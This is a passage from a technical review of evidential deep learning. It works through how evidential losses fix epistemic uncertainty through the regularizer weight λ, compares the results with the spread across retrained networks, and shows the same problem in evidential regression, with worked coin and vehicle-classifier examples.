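Shen and colleagues rewrote evidential losses as KL divergences, which makes it possible to calculate what these losses train a network to output. For the most common losses, the optimal output on familiar inputs is a Dirichlet distribution whose total concentration depends only on the number of classes and the regularizer weight λ, not on the amount of training data.

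### Three motivations for one loss

Several evidential methods have losses that look quite different. In the 2019 version of Malinin and Gales's prior network, the designer sets a target Dirichlet distribution for each labelled image. Its parameter is 1 for every wrong class and 1 plus a large number, such as 100 or 1,000, for the correct class. Training minimises the KL divergence between the network's distribution and this target.

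Joo, Chung and Seo derived their 2020 method, Belief Matching, from variational inference, which approximates Bayesian posteriors by optimisation. They average the log-loss over the predicted distribution and add λ times that distribution's divergence from a prior. Charpentier and colleagues train their posterior network with the same averaged log-loss but subtract λ times the predicted distribution's entropy. They justify this loss with the Bayesian argument of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker.

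Shen and colleagues prove that all three losses are equivalent on labelled images if the prior is flat. The flat Dirichlet density is constant, so divergence from it equals negative entropy plus a constant. Belief Matching and the posterior network therefore have the same loss. The prior network's loss matches theirs when the large number used to set its target concentration equals 1/λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Choosing the target concentration by hand therefore has the same effect as tuning the penalty weight.

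The equivalence does not cover the prior network's extra loss term for out-of-distribution examples, or the original 2018 prior network, which used the KL divergence in the opposite direction. For a thermal smudge that is a tank half the time and a truck half the time, the 2018 loss has a target with one peak near the tank corner and another near the truck corner. A single Dirichlet distribution cannot have both peaks, so the best fit is spread out.

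### Deriving the optimum

Take one input whose true class probabilities are $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, and let $Q$ be the distribution that the network predicts for it. With unlimited data, the labels occur in exactly these proportions, so the average loss at this input is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[-\ln p_k] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

Because the flat density is constant, the divergence is $\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[\ln Q(p)]$ minus a constant. Dividing everything by λ doesn't move the minimum, and the two terms then fit into a single expectation:

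$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\left[\ln Q(p) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}\ln p_k\right] + \text{const} = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(p)}{\prod_k p_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}}\right] + \text{const}$$

The product in the denominator is a Dirichlet density with parameters $1 + \eta_k/\lambda$, except for its normalising constant. The whole expression is therefore the KL divergence from $Q$ to that Dirichlet distribution, plus a constant. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is

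$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

This is the classification case of Shen and colleagues' Theorem 5.1. A sufficiently flexible network can reach the optimum at every familiar input simultaneously. Its class probabilities are then close to the true ones if λ is small. But vacuity is the same for every familiar input, regardless of how many similar pictures were in the training set.

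### The coin with a penalty

For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the unregularized loss made the distribution collapse to a point. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives parameters of 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 for heads and 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 for tails. For a coin, the derivation also works with a finite sample if we replace the true probabilities with the observed proportions.

| Tosses | Heads | Bayesian posterior | Standard deviation | Evidential optimum at λ = 0.1 | Standard deviation |
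|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.236 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.077 |
| 10 | 7 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 |
| 100 | 70 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.045 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 700 | Beta(701, 301) | 0.014 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 |

The optimal evidential distribution is exactly right after ten tosses, because λ happens to equal 1/10. It is about nine times too wide after 1,000 tosses and about three times too narrow after one. In effect, by choosing λ, the designer assigns every input an imaginary sample size of 1/λ.

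Reporting too little uncertainty may matter more in practice than the error critics usually emphasise, which is that the uncertainty fails to vanish with infinite data. Shen and colleagues use a default λ of 0.0001 in their experiments. At the optimum, this makes the model as certain about every familiar image as a Bayesian would be after seeing 10,000 labels for that image. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs per class, each with one label.

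### An alarm threshold for ten classes

Suppose an engineer trains a ten-class vehicle classifier with such a loss and wants it to raise an alarm whenever vacuity exceeds 0.2. The table shows the optimum for a perfectly clear image, whose true class has probability 1. The last column is the average entropy over the predicted distribution, the usual evidential measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It should be zero here, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

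| λ | Total concentration | Vacuity | Probability of the true class | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.091 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

With λ = 0.1, the alarm goes off for every familiar image. It also goes off for an unfamiliar image unless the network outputs more than 40 units of evidence, four times its output for familiar images. With λ = 0.01, no familiar image triggers the alarm. This change occurs at λ = 0.025, even if the training data stay the same.

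Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. If the engineer keeps λ at 0.01 but extends the list from ten vehicle types to a hundred, vacuity on familiar images rises from 0.091 to 0.50. The alarm then goes off for all familiar images, even if the network was trained on plenty of examples of each type.

An easy fix for the false alarms is to choose the threshold after training, using vacuity on held-out familiar images. The threshold then adapts to λ and the number of classes. But this treats vacuity as a score with an arbitrary scale and gives up the claim that a vacuity of 0.2 means a fifth of the belief is unassigned.

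The last column shows that λ also distorts aleatoric uncertainty. The penalty pulls the class probabilities towards even and spreads the distribution, so the network rates a clear image as ambiguous. This error nearly disappears only when λ is very small, but a λ that small also drives vacuity on familiar images towards zero, however few training examples there were.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

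Shen and colleagues tested both predictions with four methods: the 2019 prior network, Belief Matching, the posterior network and the natural posterior network (the posterior network's 2022 successor). They trained each on samples of CIFAR-10 ranging from the order of a thousand photographs to the order of ten thousand, then measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out photographs. Accuracy rose with the sample size, while mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero.

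The loss for posterior networks still favours a total evidence of 1/λ, even though their evidence formula multiplies by the number of training examples. The learned part of the network therefore seems to compensate for this multiplier, which might otherwise make the total concentration grow with the sample.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied λ from 0.001 to 0.1 and measured aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty changed with λ for each method, although the photographs and their labels stayed the same. Both experiments gave similar results on a toy problem with points drawn from three two-dimensional Gaussians.

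These results support the theorem's main prediction, but the absolute values may not match it. The scale on the CIFAR-10 plot of mutual information is marked at 0.01 and 0.1, while the formula with the default λ of 0.0001 gives less than 0.0005 for any familiar image. The researchers may have used a larger λ, or the networks may have ended far from the optimum on test images. In the second case, the experiment shows that uncertainty is insensitive to sample size, but not that it equals the theorem's value.

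The original 2018 method was not among the four that they tested in this way.

### A Bayesian model in which images share nothing

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, arrive at the same formula from a different starting point. They find that evidential training approximates an odd Bayesian model, in which each training image has its own vector of class probabilities, drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, and one label drawn from that vector.

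Under this model, a Bayesian who sees the label "tank" adds one to the tank parameter for that image and learns nothing about any other image. Carlotti and colleagues introduce λ by tempering: they raise the probability of each label to the power 1/λ, which has the same effect as observing the label 1/λ times. With three classes and λ = 0.1, the posterior for an image labelled "tank" is Dir(11, 1, 1).

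For convenience, a single neural network approximates all these posteriors, which statisticians call amortized variational inference. Carlotti and colleagues prove that fitting the network to the posteriors by minimising the total KL divergence is the same as minimising the evidential loss with weight λ. With unlimited data, they again get the parameters $1 + \eta_k/\lambda$.

Evidential training approximates a Bayesian posterior, at least when λ = 1 and no tempering is necessary. But the Bayesian model is a poor description of what anyone wants to learn. It implies that fifty thousand labelled photographs provide no information about the next one, for which the exact posterior is still the flat prior. An evidential network can classify new images only because it tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, and the Bayesian model does not include this tendency.

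Carlotti and colleagues also analyse networks that fit every training label perfectly, as large networks often can. At the global minimum, such a network outputs evidence of 1/λ for the recorded label and zero for every other class. For example, two nearly identical thermal smudges might be labelled "tank" and "truck". With λ = 0.1, a network that memorises these labels outputs Dirichlet parameters of (11, 1, 1) for one and (1, 11, 1) for the other. A network that had learned the true probabilities would output (6, 6, 1) for both. Vacuity is 3/13, or 0.23, in every case, so it cannot be used to detect that the network has memorised noise.

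They confirmed the formula on 100,000 points from two clouds, using six values of 1/λ. Predicted vacuity was 0.667 for 1/λ = 1, 0.167 for 10 and 0.020 for 100, and the measured averages agreed to three decimals. This is a clean check of the arithmetic, but an easy one, because they measured vacuity only on the training points, kept the number of points fixed, and used clouds so far apart that there was almost no ambiguity to learn.

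### Bayesian priors are choices too

A defender of evidential networks could reply that every Bayesian has to choose a prior, and that this doesn't make Bayesian uncertainty meaningless. On this view, λ is another modelling assumption, and it is good that the designer has to state it.

Suppose two statisticians estimate the probability that a coin lands heads. One starts from a flat prior and the other from Beta(50, 50), which expresses a fairly strong belief that the coin is close to fair. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, their posterior standard deviations are 0.131 and 0.047, which differ by a factor of almost three. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are 0.0145 and 0.0140, so the prior hardly affects the standard deviation any more.

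Two designers of evidential models who choose λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 get optima of Beta(8, 4) and Beta(71, 31), with standard deviations of 0.131 and 0.045. As long as 70% of the tosses are heads, these standard deviations differ by the same factor of almost three after ten tosses, 1,000 or a million.

The evidential loss adds its penalty once for every label. In the model that Carlotti and colleagues identified, each image therefore has its own unknown vector of class probabilities and its own copy of the prior. Suppose the training set for a three-class problem contains 1,000 copies of one blurry image, half labelled "tank" and half "truck". If the copies shared a single vector of class probabilities, Bayesian updating would give Dirichlet parameters of (501, 501, 1) and a vacuity of 0.003. With a separate vector and prior for each copy and λ = 1, the single output that minimizes the loss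 is (1.5, 1.5, 1), with a vacuity of 0.75.

Carlotti and colleagues also describe the version with shared vectors, in which the counts do accumulate. But it works only for inputs that repeat exactly, and photographs almost never do. Some rule has to determine how much one image should count as evidence about another, and their proposed method bases this on the density of the training data. Choosing λ doesn't provide such a rule, so the reply about priors fails as a defense of the standard losses.

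### Where the theorem stops

The theorem describes a global optimum, which real networks may not reach. Shen and colleagues themselves stop training early and keep the version with the best validation results. The zero-evidence images that Pandey and colleagues identified can stay at a vacuity of 1 regardless of what the formula predicts.

A network that falls short of the optimum could have different vacuities for different familiar images, and these differences might be somewhat informative. For instance, vacuity might be higher for images that are hard to fit. But better optimisation should shrink the differences, so they are an unreliable basis for measuring the network's knowledge.

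A more important limit is that the loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs such as the harvester, so the output for them is unconstrained. Charpentier and colleagues made this point in 2020 about networks that output Dirichlet parameters directly, and Shen and colleagues repeat it. The theorem is compatible with a vacuity of either 0.9 or 0.01 for the harvester, so it does not predict that evidential scores will fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, although λ also affects detection.

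Some losses also fall outside the theorem. Shen and colleagues mention Fisher-EDL, a 2023 method in which the network's output also changes how the loss measures errors. Rewriting this loss in the same way leaves a term that depends on the network, so the target is no longer fixed.

### The penalty as published in 2018

The formula assumes log-loss and a penalty on the whole distribution. The most notable loss it does not cover is that of Sensoy and colleagues (2018), which uses squared error and exempts the correct class from the penalty. Carlotti and colleagues present their loss as the one used in that paper, but it has the log-loss and full penalty that the formula assumes.

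Replacing log-loss with squared error makes only a modest difference. With the full penalty, the target becomes a bell curve centred on the true class probabilities, with variance λ/2 in each direction and cut off at the edges of the triangle. This is no longer a Dirichlet distribution, but Shen and colleagues' general theorem still covers this case. The target's width still depends on λ and not on the sample size.

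Exempting the correct class from the penalty changes the result much more. For a coin that always lands heads, evidence for heads is not penalized and keeps lowering the squared error and the variance. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite amount of evidence, and vacuity falls towards zero for every λ, as it did without regularization.

For a fair coin, every toss penalises evidence for the side that didn't come up. By symmetry, the optimum has the form Beta($a$, $a$), and apart from a constant the average loss is

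$$\frac{1}{2(2a+1)} + \lambda\left(\ln a - 1 + \frac{1}{a}\right)$$

As $a$ grows, the variance term on the left falls and the penalty on the right rises. The minimum is at about $a = 25$ for λ = 0.01, $a = 2.8$ for λ = 0.1 and $a = 1.12$ for λ = 1. The corresponding vacuities are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.89.

At λ = 1, the final weight in the 2018 experiments, the optimal vacuity is 0.89 for a coin that a million tosses have shown to be fair. For a coin that has come up heads ten times in ten tosses, the optimal vacuity is zero. A measure of missing knowledge should do almost the reverse. Vacuity on familiar inputs varies with the randomness of the outcome, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

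Phasing in λ doesn't change this optimum, because only the final weight determines it. It can affect which solution the network reaches, since the weak penalty lets evidence grow almost freely during the first passes through the data. The growth of evidence for clear images also slows as the loss flattens, so in practice their vacuity probably depends on how long training lasts.

Pandey and colleagues provide some evidence of how strongly λ affects real networks when the regularizer penalizes only wrong-class evidence. On CIFAR-100, a network trained without the penalty had low vacuity for all test photographs. With λ = 1, accuracy fell to 34.3%, and the class probabilities were nearly even for many of the photographs. That network's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was only 1.6% because its confidence had fallen to match its poor accuracy.

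## Does the predicted spread match the spread across retrained networks?

The theorems so far concern what evidential losses reward. Measuring the error in a trained network's epistemic uncertainty requires a correct value for each input, which no dataset provides. Jürgens and colleagues therefore compare the spread an evidential network predicts with the spread across many ordinary networks, each trained on its own sample of the data. The two clearly differed in their simulation, but their numerical measure of the difference is crude, and the comparison misses any error that all the retrained networks share.

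### Retraining as a yardstick

Suppose a hundred teams each collect 10,000 labelled vehicle images from the same source, train the same ordinary classifier, and use it to classify the same thermal smudge. If their probabilities for "tank" all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, 10,000 images are enough to determine the probability. If they range from 0.1 to 0.9, each team's probability depends heavily on which images it happened to collect.

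Jürgens and colleagues call this spread of predictions the reference distribution:

$$q_N(\theta \mid x) = \mathbb{P}\big(\hat\theta_{D_N}(x) = \theta\big), \qquad D_N \sim P^N$$

Here $P$ is the distribution that generates the data, $D_N$ is a random training set of size $N$, and $\hat\theta_{D_N}(x)$ is an ordinary network's prediction for input $x$ after training on $D_N$. They argue that a second-order distribution should be close to $q_N$ because it is meant to capture the uncertainty of this prediction.

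An ordinary learner predicts the observed proportion of heads. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, this prediction has a standard deviation across samples of $\sqrt{0.21/N}$, which is 0.145 for ten tosses and 0.0145 for 1,000. The Bayesian posteriors had almost the same spread, at 0.131 and 0.014. For a coin that always lands heads, every sample gives a prediction of 1, so the reference distribution is a single point even after one toss, while the Bayesian posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.236. The retrained predictions agree because they happen to be right, but one toss is not enough evidence to show that they are.

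Jürgens and colleagues describe their choice of reference distribution as pragmatic and do not consider the distribution a ground truth. It depends on the network's architecture, loss and optimiser. They regard it as the spread to expect when the evidential and ordinary networks use compatible choices.

### Averaging inside or outside the loss

Evidential methods average over the predicted distribution $Q$ in one of two places:

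$$\text{inner: } L_1\big(y,\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[p(y\mid\theta)]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{outer: } \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L_1(y,\, p(y\mid\theta))\big]$$

An inner loss scores the average prediction, while an outer loss averages the scores of the individual predictions. Jürgens and colleagues tabulated sixteen methods, ten of which use an outer loss, including the 2018 method. Five of the six that use an inner loss are for regression.

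For the 70% coin with log-loss, the inner loss is 0.611 for both Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300), because their means are equal. The outer loss is 0.664 for the wide distribution and 0.611 for the narrow one. An inner loss for classification therefore does not depend on the spread, while minimising an outer loss pushes the spread towards zero.

Theorem 3.3 extends the coin result of Bengs and colleagues to networks that receive varying inputs, and to regression and counts. If the loss for a single prediction is convex and the network is flexible enough, a network that outputs a point mass at every training input minimizes the unregularized outer loss. The proof again uses Jensen's inequality. Except in cases like the coin that always lands heads, a point mass cannot match the reference distribution, because predictions from finite samples vary.

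### The uncertainty budget

With a penalty for divergence from the flat distribution $Q_0$, Jürgens and colleagues rewrite training as a constrained problem. The network minimises the unregularized loss subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big[Q_i \,\|\, Q_0\big] \le t$$

where $Q_i$ is the predicted distribution for training example $i$, and λ determines the limit $t$. They interpret this as an uncertainty budget for the whole training set, which the network cannot exceed.

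The constraint sets a minimum for the total spread, not a maximum, because a small divergence from the flat distribution means a large spread. An outer loss then pushes the total down to that minimum. The network therefore has a fixed amount of uncertainty to distribute, as the word "budget" suggests, but it must distribute all of it.

Training does not push the network to predict a wider spread for rarely seen inputs, such as a truck with only twenty training pictures. At the optimum that Shen and colleagues derived for log-loss, every familiar input has the same total concentration.

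### The simulation

Jürgens and colleagues tested the comparison on a problem with one input feature $x$ and a binary label, which is positive with probability

$$\theta(x) = 0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$$

They drew training inputs uniformly from 0 to 0.5, where this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. They evaluated the networks on inputs from 0 to 1. In the half with no training data, the true probability drops to 0.1. The labels are so random that estimating the curve precisely takes many of them, even though it looks easy to learn.

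The ordinary and evidential networks both had two fully connected hidden layers and 32 neurons. The ordinary network had one output, and the evidential network had two, for the parameters of a Beta distribution. Training lasted 5,000 passes through the data. For samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, the researchers trained the ordinary network on 100 resampled training sets and compared the resulting 95% intervals with those of evidential networks.

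Without a regularizer, the outer loss produced intervals so narrow that the predictions were almost points. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially in the half without training data. The inner loss produced more uncertainty in the plotted run but did not match the reference either.

They then varied λ over 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. At 100 evenly spaced inputs, they computed the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance was relatively high in both halves of the input range, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference.

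In a second experiment, the researchers trained each kind of evidential network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, for up to 15,000 passes, changing only the initial weights. With the unregularized outer loss, both Beta parameters were still growing at the end of training, as Theorem 3.3 predicts. The penalty slowed this growth considerably. With the inner loss, the parameters varied widely between runs because many solutions have the same loss. The penalty reduced this variation too. The mismatch of the regularized networks is therefore probably not due to one particular choice of initial weights.

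If the parameters keep growing, the reported uncertainty depends on when training stops as well as on λ. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates relevance and position bias from clicks, accepts the criticism by Jürgens and colleagues and treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It deliberately uses early stopping, together with an entropy penalty, to keep the predicted distributions from collapsing to points.

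### What the distance measures

λ had surprisingly little effect on the distance, given that Jürgens and colleagues also conclude that λ tightly controls the uncertainty. For a fair coin, the standard deviation of the exact optimum rises from 0.016 at λ = 0.001 to 0.22 at λ = 0.5.

Part of the explanation may be that the Wasserstein distance depends on where a distribution lies as well as how wide it is. The reference distribution is centred on the average prediction over many samples. An evidential network is trained on only one sample, so its distribution will usually have a different centre, even if its width is correct.

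Suppose the reference is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the evidential network predicts a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, centred on a prediction drawn from the reference. The average distance is then

$$0.80\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (s-\sigma)^2}$$

This distance is 0.80σ when the predicted width is exactly right, and 1.13σ when the network predicts either no uncertainty or twice the correct width. The distance therefore only weakly distinguishes a good estimate of uncertainty from none, although it would still detect a spread many times too wide. Comparing standard deviations would have tested the paper's claim more directly, and the plotted intervals are better evidence for that claim than the distances are.

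### Could a better λ fix the mismatch?

Theorem 3.4, the formal result about regularized networks, is weak. It guarantees that for any data distribution, the predicted distribution differs from the reference for some λ ≥ 0 and some input. That λ can be zero, where Theorem 3.3 normally already establishes a mismatch for outer losses. Theorem 3.4 does not rule out another λ that gives a good match at every input.

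Shen and colleagues make the stronger claim that their exact optimum differs from the reference distribution for every choice of λ. The table compares the formula with the reference for a fair coin at the values of λ in the simulation. The last column gives the number of tosses for which the observed proportion of heads has the same standard deviation as the optimum.

| λ | Optimum for a fair coin | Standard deviation | Tosses with the same spread |
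|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Beta(501, 501) | 0.016 | 1,003 |
| 0.01 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.049 | 103 |
| 0.05 | Beta(11, 11) | 0.104 | 23 |
| 0.1 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 | 13 |
| 0.5 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.224 | 5 |

For a coin, then, a good λ exists and is roughly one divided by the number of tosses. The claim by Shen and colleagues is still literally true, because a proportion of heads can take only finitely many values and a Beta distribution is smooth. That difference hardly matters in practice, but it does matter that each λ suits only one sample size.

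Suppose the network in the simulation effectively averages labels over a tenth of the observed range. With 100 training examples, each prediction would then use about 10 labels, and the best λ would be around 0.1. With 1,000 examples, each would use about 100 labels, and the best λ would be around 0.01. Because the training inputs are evenly spread, one value of λ might work reasonably well across the observed half. The formula doesn't apply in the unobserved half, because the loss has no terms there.

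### When all the retrained networks are wrong

Jürgens and colleagues attribute epistemic uncertainty to both the variance and the bias of an estimate, but the spread of the reference distribution measures only the variance.

A model that ignores $x$ in the simulated problem would predict the overall rate of positive labels, about 0.755, for every input. With 1,000 examples, this prediction has a standard deviation of only 0.014 across retraining. The true probability at $x = 0$ is 0.5, so the error there is about 19 times the standard deviation. An evidential version of this model could match its reference distribution perfectly and still give a wrong prediction with low uncertainty at $x = 0$.

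Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make this problem central to a general criticism of epistemic uncertainty methods. They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks on a curve that changes rapidly on the left, where the noise is close to zero. Regularization kept the networks from following the curve there. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was still low, and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high because the networks had fitted their own systematic errors as noise.

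They also extend the reference distribution to include random variation in training, such as initial weights and the order of the data, which the 2024 paper mentions only in a footnote. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) had already distinguished this procedural variability from variability in the data. With $\gamma$ for the random choices in training and $\hat y$ for the predicted outcome, the variance splits into

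$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma}(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\gamma}(\hat y \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\hat y \mid D]\big)$$

Jiménez and colleagues estimated both terms by training ten networks on each of 20 samples. The members of a deep ensemble are all trained on one dataset, so the ensemble captures only the first term, and its uncertainty was below the reference. Every other method they evaluated, including ensembles trained on resampled data, also gave uncertainties systematically below the reference.

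Evidential networks are therefore not the only models whose predicted spread can fail to match the spread across retrained networks. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical applications. Even this can be unsafe for an evidential network, because a large λ can make its estimate too high, as it did for the coin after 1,000 tosses.

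### Without fresh samples

Outside simulations, engineers usually have one dataset and cannot draw a hundred more. Jiménez and colleagues suggest dividing it into separate parts and training a network on each, although this measures the spread for smaller training sets. The bootstrap instead imitates new samples by resampling or reweighting the existing examples. Shen and colleagues, inspired by the reference distribution, proposed a repair of this kind that trains networks on random subsets of the data and distils them into one network.

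Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the mutual information from a bootstrap approaches the Bayesian value as the sample grows. For a coin flipped $N$ times, their formula gives about $1/(2N)$, whereas the evidential optimum gives about $\lambda/2$ at every sample size. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and meets several regularity conditions. These assumptions exclude the kind of bias Jiménez and colleagues describe, and they are doubtful for large neural networks.

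In experiments on several deep-learning tasks, Jain and Bates found that random variation in training accounted for most of the bootstrap uncertainty. Deep ensembles captured this variation, which would explain why they work well despite using only one dataset. Jiménez and colleagues object that a bootstrap can only reuse existing examples, and in their tests the bootstrap still underestimated the reference. How much uncertainty an ensemble misses probably depends on the task.

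### A test that needs only labels

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration, which researchers can estimate from held-out labels without retraining on new samples. To do so, they group the inputs that receive the same predicted distribution and compute the proportion $r$ of positive labels in each group. The criterion is met when the average squared difference between $r$ and probabilities drawn from the predicted distribution equals that distribution's variance.

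This appears to test the spread directly, but a short calculation shows that it doesn't. For a predicted distribution $Q$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(r-\theta)^2\big] = v + (r-m)^2$$

The two sides of the criterion are equal exactly when $r = m$, whatever the variance. If 70% of the labels in a group are positive, Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300) both pass. The criterion can still reveal that a network's probabilities are unreliable for inputs with a particular spread, which an ordinary calibration check may miss because it averages over inputs with different spreads. Hoarau presents the criterion as a complement to the argument about bias. The criterion cannot replace the comparison with retrained networks, because an evidential network with a small λ can nearly satisfy it at the exact optimum, regardless of how much data the network was trained on.

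## Does evidential regression have the same problem?

Evidential regression, which predicts quantities such as a vehicle's position in two seconds' time, has the same problem as evidential classification, because one measured value per input cannot determine the epistemic uncertainty. The classification loss fixes that uncertainty at a level that depends on λ, whereas the standard regression loss favours attributing all uncertainty to missing knowledge, however much data there are. Networks avoid this outcome only because training does not reach that point.

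### Four outputs for one quantity

Amini and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Deep Evidential Regression*. The network's four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, describe a distribution over the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the bell curve behind a measured value $y$, such as a range in metres:

$$\sigma^2 \sim \mathrm{InvGamma}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma, \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

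Statisticians call this a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, and it plays the same role as the Dirichlet distribution in classification. The predicted value is γ. The two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\text{aleatoric: } \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1} \qquad\qquad \text{epistemic: } \mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of ν measurements is the variance of a single measurement divided by ν. The output ν therefore represents the number of imaginary measurements behind the prediction.

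Averaging over all possible means and variances gives a Student-t distribution for $y$, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. Its centre is γ, its squared width is $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$, and its tails become lighter as α grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the measured value, plus a penalty:

$$-\ln \mathrm{St}(y) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

The penalty in evidential regression multiplies the error by the predicted evidence. Amini and colleagues could not use the KL penalty from classification, because the divergence from a distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Replacing zero with a tiny amount of evidence made the results very sensitive to that amount. *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite Imagery* (2026) still uses their loss, applying it to the pixels that have a measured height.

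### Different uncertainties, identical fit

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the data cannot determine all four outputs. A Student-t distribution has only a centre, a width and a tail shape. The outputs β and ν affect it only through the combination

$$c = \beta\left(1 + \frac{1}{\nu}\right)$$

so a change in ν makes no difference to the fit if β changes to compensate. Here are four settings with α = 2 and $c = 2$:

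| ν | β | Squared width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Claimed evidence, 2ν + α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.818 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 | 1.998 | 2.002 |

All four give the same probability distribution over measurements, so even a million measurements could not favour one over another. The data determine the total variance, which is 2 in every row, but not how much of it is epistemic.

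The rows differ only in the penalty. With an error of 1 and λ = 0.01, it falls from 0.22 in the top row to 0.02 in the bottom one. Lowering ν therefore reduces the loss without worsening the fit. This holds for every positive λ as long as there is some error, which noisy measurements guarantee. Lowering the output α also reduces the penalty, but it gives the prediction heavier tails, so there is a trade-off between the penalty and the fit.

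As ν approaches zero, the aleatoric variance vanishes and the epistemic variance approaches the total variance. If a range sensor has random errors of about 3 metres, a network at the optimum would report nearly all of this noise as epistemic uncertainty, even after a million measurements. Meinert and Lavin (2021) had pointed out in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* that ν + 2α would be a better count of the evidence than 2ν + α. That correction does not solve the problem, because the penalty still grows with ν.

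Meinert and colleagues write that the loss can reach its minimum independently of the data. This is slightly too strong, since the data still determine γ, α and $c$. But at the optimum the data have no influence on the division of the variance into two kinds, which is the method's main attraction.

Amini and colleagues observed that the network was overconfident with λ = 0 and reported too much uncertainty when λ was too large. At the exact optimum, ν is undetermined when λ = 0 and goes to zero for any positive λ, so λ has no gradual effect there. The effect they saw must therefore depend on how far training progresses.

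### The general theorem, and why counts are different

Jürgens and colleagues, who include Meinert, generalised this argument in their Theorem 3.2, which covers inner losses without a penalty. Such a loss has the same value for all second-order distributions that give the same average prediction. Several distributions can give the same average prediction in classification and, as the table above shows, in regression, but for counts only one can.

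Suppose a network predicts how many vehicles will pass a sensor in an hour. The usual model is a Poisson distribution with an unknown rate, and the network outputs a gamma distribution over that rate, with parameters $a$ and $b$. Averaging over the rate gives a negative binomial distribution with mean $a/b$ and variance $a/b + a/b^2$. If the hourly counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, only $a = 4$ and $b = 1$ match both.

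Even if the best parameters are unique, they may not measure ignorance. The counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows because traffic differs from hour to hour, and the gamma distribution describes those hourly differences. Its best parameters would still be 4 and 1 after a million hours of observation. Jürgens and colleagues therefore consider epistemic uncertainty arbitrary for counts too.

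They also tested regression on noisy measurements of the curve $y = x^3$, replacing Amini and colleagues' penalty with an entropy penalty. The predicted values agreed well with those of retrained ordinary networks, but the epistemic uncertainty did not match the reference distribution. Without a penalty, training with the inner loss again gave very different parameters from run to run.

An entropy penalty selects a single value of ν, but that value is the same for every dataset. Substituting $\beta = c\nu/(1+\nu)$ into the entropy formula leaves one term that depends only on ν, $\ln \nu - \tfrac32\ln(1+\nu)$, which is largest at ν = 2. At the exact optimum, a third of the variance is therefore epistemic for every input, sample size and positive λ. If the designer computes the entropy over the standard deviation instead of the variance, the optimum moves to ν = 1 and the epistemic share rises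 to one half, even with the same data.

### Why it looks useful anyway

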